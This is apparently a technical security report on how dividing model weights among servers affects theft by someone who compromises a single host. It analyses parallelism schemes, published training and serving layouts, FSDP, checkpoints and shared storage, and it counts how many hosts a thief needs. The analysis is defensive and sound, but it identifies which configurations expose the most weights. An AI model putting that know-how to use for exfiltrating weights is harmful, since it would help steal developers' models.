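# Does Splitting Model Weights Across Many Servers Limit Theft From One Compromised Server?

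## How weights are divided among servers, and what a compromised server exposes

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the model's layers fit together can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it without paying for the training. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*, a study of weight theft from rented servers, that the trained model is many developers' entire product. States also have a motive to steal weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable governments, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect those governments to target models that can automate AI research.

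Large models do not fit on one chip. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, put the largest models of the time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A GPU, the kind of processor that does most of the arithmetic in AI, has much less memory. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a survey from ETH Zurich by Besta, Schmidt and colleagues. A trillion-weight model therefore needs at least eleven MI300Xs, and each holds less than a tenth of the weights.

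Operators divide models in this way for memory and speed, but the division can also limit what a thief gets from one machine. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) build a deliberate defence on that idea in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. In ordinary clusters, which are not designed to prevent theft, a single GPU does hold only a fraction of the model. But an intruder usually controls a whole host (often called a node), which is one server with its own operating system and typically four or eight GPUs. A host can hold a much larger share of the model than a single GPU does.

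A replica is one complete working copy of the model, on one host or several, and a busy service runs many replicas at once. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. An attention part in each layer relates the tokens to one another, then a small router picks a few experts to process each token. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights in each pass, according to vLLM, an open-source software project for running language models. The other 634 billion must still be in memory somewhere, because processing the next token may require them.

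### Four ways to divide a toy model

Take a model with eight layers, each with one set of attention weights and eight experts, and four hosts to put it on. Suppose that every expert, and every layer's attention weights, are the same size, and call that size one unit. Each layer then has nine units and the model has 72. (The toy leaves out the routers, which are tiny, and the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.)

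Data parallelism copies the whole model to every host. In serving, each copy answers different requests, as vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment* describes. In training, each copy processes different examples, and the hosts combine their corrections to keep the copies identical. Fully sharded data parallelism, a variant for training, saves memory by splitting the parameters among the hosts, so each host in the toy cluster stores 18 units. The GPUs still reassemble each layer when they compute it.

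Tensor parallelism splits every layer across devices. Each device holds a slice of every large matrix and computes a partial result, and the devices must add up their partial results before the next step can begin. AWS's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)* describes GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, split across eight processor cores. Each core holds 25,136 of the 201,088 rows in the vocabulary table and 8 of the 64 attention heads. It also holds 384 of the 3,072 columns of each of the 32 experts in every layer, so no core has a complete expert. Only small items such as the router exist in full on every core.

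Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. Each device, or group of devices, holds consecutive layers, known as a stage, and passes its output to the next stage. In the toy cluster, the first host would hold all of layers 1 and 2, the second all of layers 3 and 4, and so on.

Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different devices. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes three steps in which each device sends its tokens to the devices that hold the chosen experts, runs its own experts on the tokens it receives, and returns the results to the devices that sent the tokens.

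Operators usually don't divide the attention weights this way. vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* describes a common setting in which every GPU keeps a complete copy of them. Operators accept the duplication because, in some model designs, splitting the attention weights would force every GPU to store the same record of each conversation (vLLM, 2026). A host in the toy cluster therefore holds eight units of attention weights and sixteen units of expert weights, which is more than a quarter of the model.

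| Scheme | Weights on one host | Units out of 72 | Hosts that together hold the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Everything | 72 | 1 |
| Tensor parallelism | A quarter of every matrix in all eight layers | 18 | 4 |
| Pipeline parallelism | Two complete layers | 18 | 4 |
| Expert parallelism | All attention weights, and two experts in each layer | 24 | 4 |

All of these schemes need constant communication, much of it through collective operations, in which a whole group of GPUs takes part. An all-reduce adds up the members' partial results and gives every member the sum. An all-gather gives every member a copy of the pieces held by all the others. In an all-to-all, each member sends different pieces to different members, and a broadcast sends the same data from one member to all the others.

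During ordinary serving under tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, GPUs exchange activations, the intermediate results of the computation, while the weights stay where they are. An intruder who watches one host's traffic sees users' data in numerical form but does not directly receive the other hosts' weights. The same communication operations can also carry weights, as when a training cluster broadcasts a new version of the model to the machines that serve it. Some serving software also moves weights. For example, vLLM's optional load balancer shifts experts between GPUs to even out the work, by default every 3,000 steps, and can keep extra copies of busy experts. An intruder who stayed on one host for weeks could in principle collect more experts than the host holds at any one moment.

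### Why the host matters more than the GPU

So far, the toy cluster has treated each host as a single device. If each host instead has eight GPUs, for 32 in all, what a host holds depends on how operators place the pieces. They put the schemes that communicate most where the links are fastest.

Tensor parallelism requires a lot of communication. According to Besta and colleagues, one widely used implementation performs two all-reduces per layer when the model is answering requests. The toy model would therefore need sixteen for each token it generates. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) puts NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, at about 160 gigabytes per second inside a host, and InfiniBand, a common network between hosts, at about 50. This gap is the reason for the usual advice, given in NVIDIA's *Deciding Model Sharding Strategy*, to use tensor parallelism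 alone if the model fits on one host, and otherwise to use tensor parallelism within each host and pipeline parallelism between hosts.

Under that advice, a toy model that needs all four hosts is split into 32 pieces of 2.25 units, one per GPU. The thief still needs only four machines, because each host holds all eight slices of its two layers. If the model fits on one host, the operator would more likely run four replicas, one per host, each split into eight slices. Each GPU would then hold an eighth of the model, but every host would hold all of it. Expert parallelism can also place a whole model on one host. vLLM gives a configuration that runs DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

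Whether a model fits on one host depends partly on how many bytes each weight takes. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes two terabytes, which is too much for a host with eight MI300X chips, since they have about 1.5 terabytes of memory between them. At one byte per weight, the model takes one terabyte and fits, with some room left for the computation. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describe a shift in AI data centres towards such compact formats. Operators adopt them for speed and economy, but they also allow a complete model to fit on fewer machines.

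Some newer hardware, however, lets tensor parallelism span hosts without using the slow network. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack does this by extending NVLink across hosts. NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes a rack of this type with 72 GPUs in 18 trays. Each tray has four GPUs and its own operating system, so each is a separate host. On such a rack, an operator could cut the toy model into 32 slices over eight trays, and a thief would need to compromise all eight to get every slice. The claim that tensor parallelism stays inside one host is therefore a rule of thumb based on link speeds, and it has to be checked against the actual machines.

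### What a compromised host gives away

In this report, a host is compromised when an intruder can read its memory, including GPU memory, and use its credentials, the keys and passwords that identify it to other machines. A break-in may give less access than this if the intruder starts inside a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment that can use only some of the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson list escape from such an environment to the host among the threats to AI data centres.

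While a model is serving requests, its weights are unencrypted in GPU memory because the GPUs need the actual numbers, so encryption on disk or on the network does not help much at this point. Methods for computing on encrypted data were not yet fast enough for large models when Pattern Labs and Anthropic reviewed them in 2025. Jain and colleagues propose software that scrambles how the weights are arranged in memory, which would make them harder to steal by tapping the hardware from outside. Their threat model excludes an attacker with full control of the host's operating system, who could defeat any defence of that kind.

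A compromised host may also expose weights kept in storage. For a model that spans several hosts, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* advises operators to download the model to every host or put it on a file system that all the hosts can reach. Either way, a host whose GPUs hold only a quarter of the weights can read all of them from storage. Each tray in the rack that NVIDIA describes has about 15 terabytes of drives for caching data, enough for seven copies of a two-terabyte model. An operator could split the stored weights beforehand and let each host read only its own piece, but that is a separate security measure that dividing the model among GPUs does not provide.

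The main hardware defence against a compromised host is a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware can sign a statement of what code is running in that area, called an attestation, and a key server can require one before releasing the keys that decrypt the weights.

A trusted execution environment could considerably change what a single compromised host exposes, but Jain and colleagues observe that the protection has to cover every machine that handles weights, because one unprotected host defeats it. They put the slowdown at roughly 10 to 20 percent and report that most serving runs without the protection. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for GPUs and similar chips that keep weights safe even when the host is compromised. They find that current products fall short. For example, memory isolation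 on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted execution environment in the host's main processor.

### Four questions for any cluster

How much a thief gains from one compromised host comes down to four questions:

1. What does the host store, in GPU memory, in ordinary memory and on disk?
2. What passes through it, even briefly, while it works or when it receives an update?
3. How many hosts give full coverage, that is, at least one copy of every distinct piece of the model?
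4. What is an incomplete copy worth?

A thief must compromise a minimum number of hosts to get all the weights, but replicas give the thief more choice of which hosts to target. Suppose the toy model runs as a four-stage pipeline, with one stage per host. With one replica, the thief must break into four particular machines. With twenty replicas, there are eighty machines, and for each stage the thief can break into any one of the twenty that hold it. The stages can come from different replicas because all replicas have identical weights.

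As a rough calculation, suppose each host independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. With one replica split across four hosts, the chance that an attacker gets the whole model is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. With twenty such replicas, it is (1 − 0.95²⁰)⁴, or about 17 percent. If each of the eighty hosts held a complete replica instead, it would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98 percent. Splitting therefore makes theft harder in this model, but much less so for a large service than for a single replica. These results also depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Hosts in a cluster normally run the same software and often trust one another, so an attack that compromises one may well compromise the rest.

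Two incomplete copies of a model can be the same size but contain different parts of it. A thief with one pipeline host has two working layers and nothing from the other six. One tensor-parallel host holds just as many weights, but only a quarter of each matrix, so no layer works as trained. The expert-parallel host has the attention weights of every layer and a quarter of the experts, and a model in that state might still produce usable text.

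## Training clusters: Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3

A training run uses many copies of a model to process different examples at the same time, so it needs far more hosts than one copy does. Developers of closed models rarely publish their layouts, but two older runs were described in enough detail to count the hosts a thief would have needed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (weights), on up to 16,384 GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the layout that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, the 671-billion-parameter model on which it built DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 GPUs. Both companies released the finished weights to the public, so nobody needs to steal them, but other developers still train models with the same methods.

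### Llama 3 405B: sixteen pieces, 128 copies of each

Meta's servers have eight H100 GPUs each, so 16,384 GPUs fill 2,048 servers. Its largest configuration combined 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way data parallelism (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384). Tensor parallelism was kept inside the server, as usual, so each server's eight GPUs held all eight tensor slices of one pipeline stage.

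Each stage held about a sixteenth of the model, or about 25 billion parameters, which take up 51 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Each GPU held an eighth of that, about 6 gigabytes. The model has 126 layers, and Meta gave the first and last stages one layer fewer than the others because those stages also handle the model's input and output.

Meta used an interleaved schedule, in which each group of GPUs runs several short blocks of layers from different depths of the model, to reduce the time GPUs spend waiting. The layers on one host were therefore not consecutive. Meta removed one layer from the first block, leaving only the table that turns tokens into numbers, which suggests that each block was a single layer. A host in the middle of the pipeline would then have held eight layers spaced sixteen layers apart. These may be worth less to a thief than eight consecutive layers.

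The run had 128 data-parallel copies, so 128 hosts held each stage. A thief would have needed one host from each of the 16 stages, or 16 of the 2,048 hosts, which is less than one percent of the cluster. The number of copies does not affect this, so 16 hosts would also have been enough when Meta trained on 8,192 GPUs with 64 copies. For very long texts, Meta used 16-way context parallelism and 8-way data parallelism. Context parallelism divides the text among GPUs without dividing the weights further, so 16 × 8 = 128 hosts still held each stage.

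The physical arrangement of the servers may also have made theft easier. Meta's racks hold two servers each, and it numbers GPUs by tensor slice first, then by pipeline stage, then by copy of the model. If the numbering followed the physical order of the servers, the sixteen servers holding one complete copy were in eight neighbouring racks. An attack that spread from each server to its neighbours could then have collected a whole copy while breaking into few servers it didn't need.

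### Hosts taken at random

Sixteen hosts are enough only for a thief who can pick them. A thief who gets into hosts at random will often land on a stage already in hand. Suppose there are S distinct pieces, all equally common. The first host always yields a new piece. Once the thief has j pieces, the next host yields a new one with probability (S − j)/S, so finding one takes S/(S − j) more hosts on average. Adding up these waits, from j = 0 to j = S − 1, gives

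S × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/S).

For S = 16, the sum in brackets is about 3.38 and the total is about 54 hosts, or 2.6 percent of Meta's cluster. The last missing stage accounts for 16 of those hosts.

This formula allows the thief to hit the same host twice. With 2,048 hosts the error is negligible, but in a small cluster with few copies it is large. For an exact average, take N hosts with n copies of each piece, and let every host fall at a random moment between 0 and 1. By time t the thief has a given piece with probability 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ, and has all S pieces with that probability raised to the power S. Working out the average completion time and converting it into a number of hosts gives

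(N + 1) × [1 − n/(n + 1) × 2n/(2n + 1) × … × Sn/(Sn + 1)].

The exact number of hosts for the Llama 3 cluster is 53, one fewer than before, and it is the same for the configuration with half as many GPUs.

A real intruder would probably do better than choosing hosts at random. Each host must hold information about its own place in the layout and how to reach the hosts it exchanges data with, and an intruder on that host can read it.

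### DeepSeek-V3: smaller pieces, fewer copies

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 GPUs, again with eight to a host, in a cluster of 256 hosts. It used 16-way pipeline parallelism and 64-way expert parallelism, which spread each layer's experts over eight hosts. It did not use tensor parallelism. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a follow-up on the hardware, explains that tensor parallelism was inefficient because NVLink in H800 servers runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The slower links therefore helped determine how much of the model each host held.

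Each of the sixteen pipeline positions had 128 GPUs, or 16 hosts. One full set of experts filled eight hosts, so each position had two sets. Each host held an eighth of the experts in its layers and all of those layers' attention weights. If every position had held one block of layers, the model would have been split into 16 × 8 = 128 distinct pieces with two copies of each, and a thief would have needed half the hosts in the cluster to steal the whole model.

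The actual number was lower because of DualPipe, DeepSeek's pipeline scheduling method. In an ordinary pipeline, the GPUs at the far end sit idle until the first examples reach them. DualPipe feeds examples in from both ends at once, so the GPUs at the first position must hold both the first block of layers, for examples travelling one way, and the last block, for examples travelling the other way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DualPipe needs twice as much memory for parameters as ordinary schedules, and that the shallowest and deepest layers sit at the same position.

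Positions 1 and 16 thus hold the same two blocks, positions 2 and 15 share another two, and so on through eight pairs. If paired positions also divide the experts among their hosts in the same way, there are 8 × 8 = 64 distinct pieces, each on four hosts. A thief would then have needed to reach at least 64 hosts, a quarter of the cluster. DeepSeek adopted DualPipe for speed, but its second copy of the parameters halved the number of hosts a thief had to reach.

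Each of those hosts held a little more than a sixty-fourth of the model, or over ten billion parameters. The share was more than a sixty-fourth because every host that runs a layer holds all of that layer's attention weights. A thief who compromised eight hosts, one from each pair of positions, would therefore have obtained all the attention weights and an eighth of the experts.

In addition to the weights on the GPUs, DeepSeek kept a running average of the parameters in the hosts' ordinary memory, which it used to estimate how well the model would perform later in training. An intruder who could read a host's ordinary memory but not its GPU memory could still have taken an averaged copy of that host's share of the parameters.

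| Training run | Hosts | Distinct pieces | Hosts holding each piece | Fewest hosts for full coverage | Average number if taken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 16 (0.8%) | 53 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 405B, 8,192 GPUs | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 16 (1.6%) | 53 (5.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 64 | 4 | 64 (25%) | 175 (68%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the second copy | 256 | 128 | 2 | 128 (50%) | 237 (93%) |

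The random counts in the table use the exact formula. The simpler formula gives 304 hosts for DeepSeek-V3, which is more than the cluster had.

The minimum number of hosts needed for full coverage equals the number of distinct pieces, and its share of the cluster is one divided by the number of copies. A thief therefore needed at least four times as many hosts for DeepSeek-V3 as for Llama 3, but 32 times as large a share of the cluster. If each host must be broken into separately, the number of hosts is the better measure, and 64 is only moderately worse for the thief than 16. If a flaw exposes some fraction of all hosts, the share matters more. Five percent of Meta's cluster is about 102 hosts, nearly twice the average number needed, and the chance of full coverage is about 98 percent if each host is compromised independently with that probability. Five percent of DeepSeek's cluster is 13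 hosts, too few to cover 64 pieces.

### Newer runs and the pull towards larger pieces

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) builds on the V3 training framework and keeps DualPipe, but its description of the framework omits the number of GPUs and the degrees of parallelism. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, restates the layout of Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each copy of the model occupied 256 GPUs, with 16 pipeline stages and the experts of each stage spread over 16 GPUs. At eight GPUs per host, each stage covers two hosts, and a thief would need access to 32 hosts to steal the whole model.

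Two reports from the South Korean company SK Telecom show a layout changing. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) compares two arrangements on a test cluster of 64 hosts with H200 GPUs. The first had 8 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 32 GPUs, while the second had 16 stages and spread them over 8. The second raised the speed of each GPU from 95 to 261 trillion operations per second, and the company chose it for training. The company attributes the first arrangement's poor result partly to that cluster's network, so the gain may not carry over to other clusters.

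Assuming eight GPUs per host, the first arrangement spreads each stage's experts across four hosts, which splits the weights into 32 distinct pieces with two copies of each. In the second, each host holds a complete stage, so there are 16 pieces with four copies of each. The second arrangement is faster, but it halves the minimum number of hosts an attacker must compromise to get all the weights, from 32 to 16. If the attacker compromises hosts at random, the average number needed falls from about 55 to 36.

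SK Telecom split its next model into even larger pieces. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model trained on 512 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 64 hosts. Training used eight pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, and each stage's experts were kept inside one host. One host therefore held about an eighth of the model, or 86 billion parameters. A thief could get the whole model from eight hosts, one from each stage, or from 18 on average if the hosts were chosen at random. Eight is an eighth of the number needed for DeepSeek-V3, which is a slightly smaller model.

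GPUs with more memory make such layouts possible, and slow links between hosts make them attractive. *K2-V2* (2025), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models on a model unrelated to Kimi K2, advises developers with enough GPU memory and a small batch of examples per step to consider dropping pipeline parallelism, because training then runs faster. Its model used only tensor, sequence and data parallelism. Sequence parallelism, like context parallelism, divides the text being processed. If tensor parallelism splits such a model only among the GPUs within a host, every host in the cluster works with the whole model.

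### Fully sharded data parallelism: what a host stores and what it sees

So far the count has been based on the weights each host stores. With fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), that is an unreliable guide to what an attacker could steal from one host, because each GPU stores small pieces of the model and repeatedly assembles larger ones.

The method addresses a waste of memory in ordinary data parallelism. In each training step, the model makes predictions in a forward pass, and a backward pass then computes the gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. A program called the optimizer applies the changes and keeps its own records on every parameter. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) count 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up: two for the parameter, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer's records, which include a second, more precise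 copy of the parameter. Under ordinary data parallelism, every GPU stores all of this.

ZeRO removes the duplication in three stages. ZeRO-1 divides the optimizer's records among the GPUs, ZeRO-2 also divides the gradients, and ZeRO-3 also divides the parameters. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes for all three, or about 16 gigabytes per GPU when ZeRO-3 divides them among 1,024 GPUs. Under ZeRO-1, which DeepSeek used for V3, each GPU still keeps a complete working copy of the parameters assigned to it. At the end of every step, GPUs that hold the same parameters exchange the updated values through an all-gather.

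FSDP in PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning, follows the ZeRO-3 idea. As Zhao, Gu and colleagues explain in *PyTorch FSDP* (2023), the software divides the model into units, each made up of one or more layers. It joins all the parameters of a unit into one long list and cuts the list into equal pieces, one for each GPU. A training step then runs as follows:

1. Just before a unit's turn in the forward pass, an all-gather gives every GPU all the pieces of that unit.
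2. Each GPU runs the complete unit on its own examples, then deletes the pieces that came from other GPUs and moves on to the next unit.
3. In the backward pass the GPUs go through the units in reverse order. They gather each one again, compute its gradients and delete the borrowed pieces.
4. The GPUs add up their gradients, and each receives the total for its own piece only.
5. The optimizer on each GPU updates that piece.

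In the toy cluster of four single-GPU hosts, each host permanently stores 18 of the model's 72 units. If FSDP gathers one layer at a time, each host needs room for nine more, so it holds at most 27 units in memory at once. By the end of one forward pass, all 72 have been in its memory. Every GPU receives the parameters twice in each training step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that this raises total communication to 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism.

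Under tensor parallelism, by contrast, no GPU ever has to assemble a complete set of parameters, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

As a cluster grows, the gap widens between the weights each host stores and the weights an intruder on that host could see. If Meta had trained Llama 3 405B on 2,048 hosts with FSDP alone, each host would have stored about 200 million parameters, or 0.4 gigabytes at 16 bits. An intruder who read a host's memory once would have obtained those parameters and the few layers in use at the time, but could have seen all 810 gigabytes by staying for a full forward pass.

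Meta's figures for speed and batch size imply that a training step took about six seconds, on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Steps would have taken longer with FSDP alone, because far more data would have crossed the network, but the wait would still have been minutes at most.

The intruder also would not have to copy every layer at the same training step. The optimizer changes the parameters slightly at each step, so layers copied at different steps come from slightly different versions of the model. Indirect evidence suggests that versions close in time fit together well. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models for which a later phase of training began from the average of several recent versions. For the largest model, these were four versions taken 1,500 steps apart. Averaging whole versions differs from joining layers of different ages, but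 it would work badly if the parameters had moved far between versions. A thief who copied the layers over a few hundred steps would probably get a model close to the real one.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B with FSDP alongside tensor and pipeline parallelism. Each all-gather connected the 128 GPUs that held the same tensor slice of the same pipeline stage, so it could only assemble parameters from that stage. Stages exchanged only activations and gradients. Each host permanently stored optimizer state for about 1/2,048 of the model, but it gathered parameters for 1/16 of the model. Meta did not split these parameters up again after the forward pass, which avoided a second all-gather. A host therefore held its whole stage in GPU memory for much of each step, and an intruder would not have had to capture the layers one by one.

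FSDP can also be set to store more of the model on each host. Zhao and colleagues describe hybrid sharding, in which the GPUs in each smaller group together hold a complete copy. If each group consists of the GPUs in a single host, the all-gathers stay on the fast links inside the server, but every host stores the entire model, and an intruder needs to read its memory only once. Operators choose between this setting and full sharding by trading memory against speed, but the choice also determines whether a host permanently holds a tiny fraction of the model or all of it.

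*K2-Horizon* describes a current use of FSDP without pipeline stages. The developers trained on hosts with eight H200 GPUs and divided parameters, gradients and optimizer states among the data-parallel GPUs. For their dense models (those without experts), which have up to 32 billion parameters, this arrangement doesn't confine any layer to particular hosts, so a host that has all the tensor slices receives every layer in each step. The largest model in the family, with 375 billion parameters, uses experts. Expert parallelism could keep some of them on other hosts, because FSDP gathers parameters only among GPUs that share the same experts.

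### Checkpoints

Training runs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the optimizer's records, so that they can resume after a failure. The GPUs write each checkpoint in pieces that together contain the whole model. In Meta's run, each GPU saved its own state to a 240-petabyte storage system on 7,500 servers. The K2-Horizon developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and copied completed ones to Amazon's S3 cloud storage.

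Hosts need some access to these files because a replacement for a failed machine has to load the failed machine's piece. A host that takes over different stages can collect more than one piece over time. Unless the operator limits each host to the files for its current position, shared storage removes the protection of splitting the weights, as it can in serving, even in a cluster laid out like DeepSeek's.

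## Serving clusters: DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

A thief who wanted DeepSeek-V3 from its training cluster would have had to reach at least 64 hosts. The other machines that serve the model to users after training can each hold a much larger share of it, because serving doesn't need gradients or optimizer state. Those account for 14 of the 16 bytes per parameter in the training setup that Rajbhandari and colleagues analysed. A serving host can store each weight in one byte, so V3's 671 billion weights take up about 0.67 terabytes. A single server with eight H200 GPUs can hold the entire model, since each GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.13 terabytes.

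### Whole models on one server

vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* gives this single-host set-up as the default for R1, which has the same size and structure as V3.

One of DeepSeek's own servers could not have held all of V3's weights in GPU memory. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the company serves its models on H800 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A server's eight GPUs have 640 gigabytes in total, about 30 gigabytes less than V3 needs at 8 bits per weight.

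More compact formats remove even that obstacle. NVIDIA publishes a 4-bit version of R1 that vLLM runs on four B200 GPUs, half the GPUs in a typical server. On newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory, 4-bit DeepSeek weights need two GPUs (vLLM, 2026), so a server with eight of these chips has room for four complete copies. Converting a finished model to 4 bits changes its weights slightly, so a thief who takes the converted version gets an approximation of the original. But some developers now train their models to work with 4-bit weights, and a thief who takes the 4-bit version of such a model gets the original.

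These formats have offset much of the growth in model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as V3. But its experts use 4-bit weights, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the stored model at 832 gibibytes (0.89 terabytes), only a third more than V3 at 8 bits. It fits on one server with eight H200s. Kimi K2 shows the same effect. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* says this trillion-parameter model needs at least 16 H800s, or two hosts, at 8 bits. vLLM's *Kimi K2.5* describes a setup that runs a later version on four GB200 GPUs in one host.

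### Kimi K3: one, two or four hosts

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most of them are 4-bit, and the cloud company Lambda puts the stored model at about 1.56 terabytes. Even this model fits on a single NVIDIA DGX B300 host, though only "barely" according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The host's eight GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total.

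NVIDIA also publishes recipes for running K3 on its rack systems with Dynamo, its serving software. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, each replica uses either 8 GB300 GPUs or 16 GB200 GPUs. These racks have four GPUs per host, so the 8 GB300s make two hosts, and NVIDIA counts the 16 GB200s as four. Tensor parallelism spans the hosts over NVLink, so each host holds half of every large matrix in the GB300 setup and a quarter in the GB200 setup.

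| Hardware for one replica of Kimi K3 | GPUs | Hosts | Share of the weights in one host's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | 8 | 1 | All |
| GB300 rack | 8 | 2 | Half |
| H200 servers | 16 | 2 | Half |
| GB200 rack | 16 | 4 | A quarter |

The B300 server and the GB300 replica have the same number of GPUs with the same amount of memory. A thief has to compromise one host for the B300 server and two for the GB300 replica only because NVIDIA puts eight GPUs under each operating system in the server and four in the rack.

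One of NVIDIA's GB300 recipes runs three replicas on six hosts, but a thief still needs only two of the six.

The two-host set-ups also halve the model differently. In vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), tensor parallelism splits every layer across both H200 servers, while Lambda gives each host one of two pipeline stages.

These shares describe GPU memory only, and a host can again read the rest of the weights from storage. For GB200, NVIDIA lets operators keep a complete copy on every host's local drive or use a shared volume, and the GB300 recipes also use a shared volume. Without further restrictions, any one host can read all 1.56 terabytes, even in the four-host layout.

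### How DeepSeek served V3

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the speed depends mostly on how fast the GPUs can read their memory. Large services often run the two phases on separate groups of hosts, each with its own complete copy of the model. The prefill hosts send the decode hosts a record of the conversation, but no weights.

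DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an early 2025 overview of its serving system, describes a prefill unit with 32 GPUs across 4 hosts and a decode unit with 144 GPUs across 18 hosts. Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 routed experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token. Some routed experts are much busier than others, so DeepSeek added 32 redundant copies, for a total of 288 routed expert copies per layer. Each prefill GPU held nine of these and each decode GPU held two. Every GPU also had the shared expert and a complete set of attention weights.

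Each prefill host thus held 72 expert copies per layer, or 28 percent of the 256 routed experts if all the copies were different. Three hosts held only 216 copies, so a thief would have needed all four to get every expert. Each decode host held 16 copies per layer, at most 6 percent of the experts, so a thief would have needed at least 16 hosts to get them all.

A thief would almost certainly have needed all 18 hosts to take a complete snapshot of one decode unit. The thief could skip a host only if every expert on it, in all 58 mixture-of-experts layers, also had a copy on another host. Only 32 of the 288 expert copies in each layer were redundant.

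A host's share of all the weights was a little larger than its share of the experts. The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply that the routed experts contain about 654 billion of the 671 billion parameters. The other 17 billion are mostly attention weights and shared experts. If every host held all 17 billion, a prefill host had up to about 200 billion parameters, or 30 percent of the model, and a decode host had about 58 billion, or 9 percent. By the same arithmetic, a host in the training cluster had about 12 billion, so a thief could get about as many parameters from one prefill host as from sixteen training hosts.

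DeepSeek's traffic figures give a rough count of these units. Over one day in February 2025, its V3 and R1 services took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. DeepSeek reports that each host averaged 73,700 tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 in decode. At those speeds, the day's traffic would have occupied about 95 prefill hosts and 131 decode hosts, which together match the reported average of 227. That is about 24 prefill units and 7 decode units, divided between the two models, and a thief would have needed only one of the prefill units.

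The decode layout had also changed within a few months. In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described a decode unit of 40 hosts with one expert per GPU. That layout required at least 32 hosts for full coverage, twice as many as the later one.

| Copy of DeepSeek-V3 | Hosts in one unit | Largest share of routed experts on one host | Fewest hosts for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
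| Training cluster | 256 | 1.6% | 64 |
| Decode, December 2024 | 40 | 3.1% | 32 |
| Decode, February 2025 | 18 | 6.3% | 16 |
| Prefill | 4 | 28% | 4 |
| One server with eight H200s | 1 | 100% | 1 |

All five rows concern the same model, and a thief can target whichever copy is easiest to take. If all hosts are equally hard to break into, the least divided copy determines how exposed the model is, and dividing the other copies more finely doesn't help. In practice hosts differ, and an operator could guard a single-host replica more closely than a large cluster, but the weights would then be protected by the closer guarding rather than by the number of hosts.

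*Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a post on the blog of the research organisation LMSYS, describes a similar layout for Kimi K2, with 4 prefill hosts and 12 decode hosts of eight H200s each. K2 has 384 experts per layer. The decode hosts held these plus 96 redundant copies, or 40 per host. Each decode host therefore had at most about a tenth of the experts, and collecting every expert would take at least ten of the twelve hosts. The four prefill hosts again held the whole model between them.

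### Experts that move between hosts

The counts so far describe one moment, but the busiest experts change with the traffic. Mathematics questions and law questions may keep different experts busy, and the whole layer has to wait for the most heavily loaded GPU. Load balancers therefore count the tokens each expert receives and periodically rearrange the experts to balance the load across GPUs. vLLM does this without restarting the model. DeepSeek's 2024 report gives ten minutes as an example interval.

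How quickly an intruder on one host could collect extra experts this way depends on what the balancer moves, and has to be inferred from how the software works.

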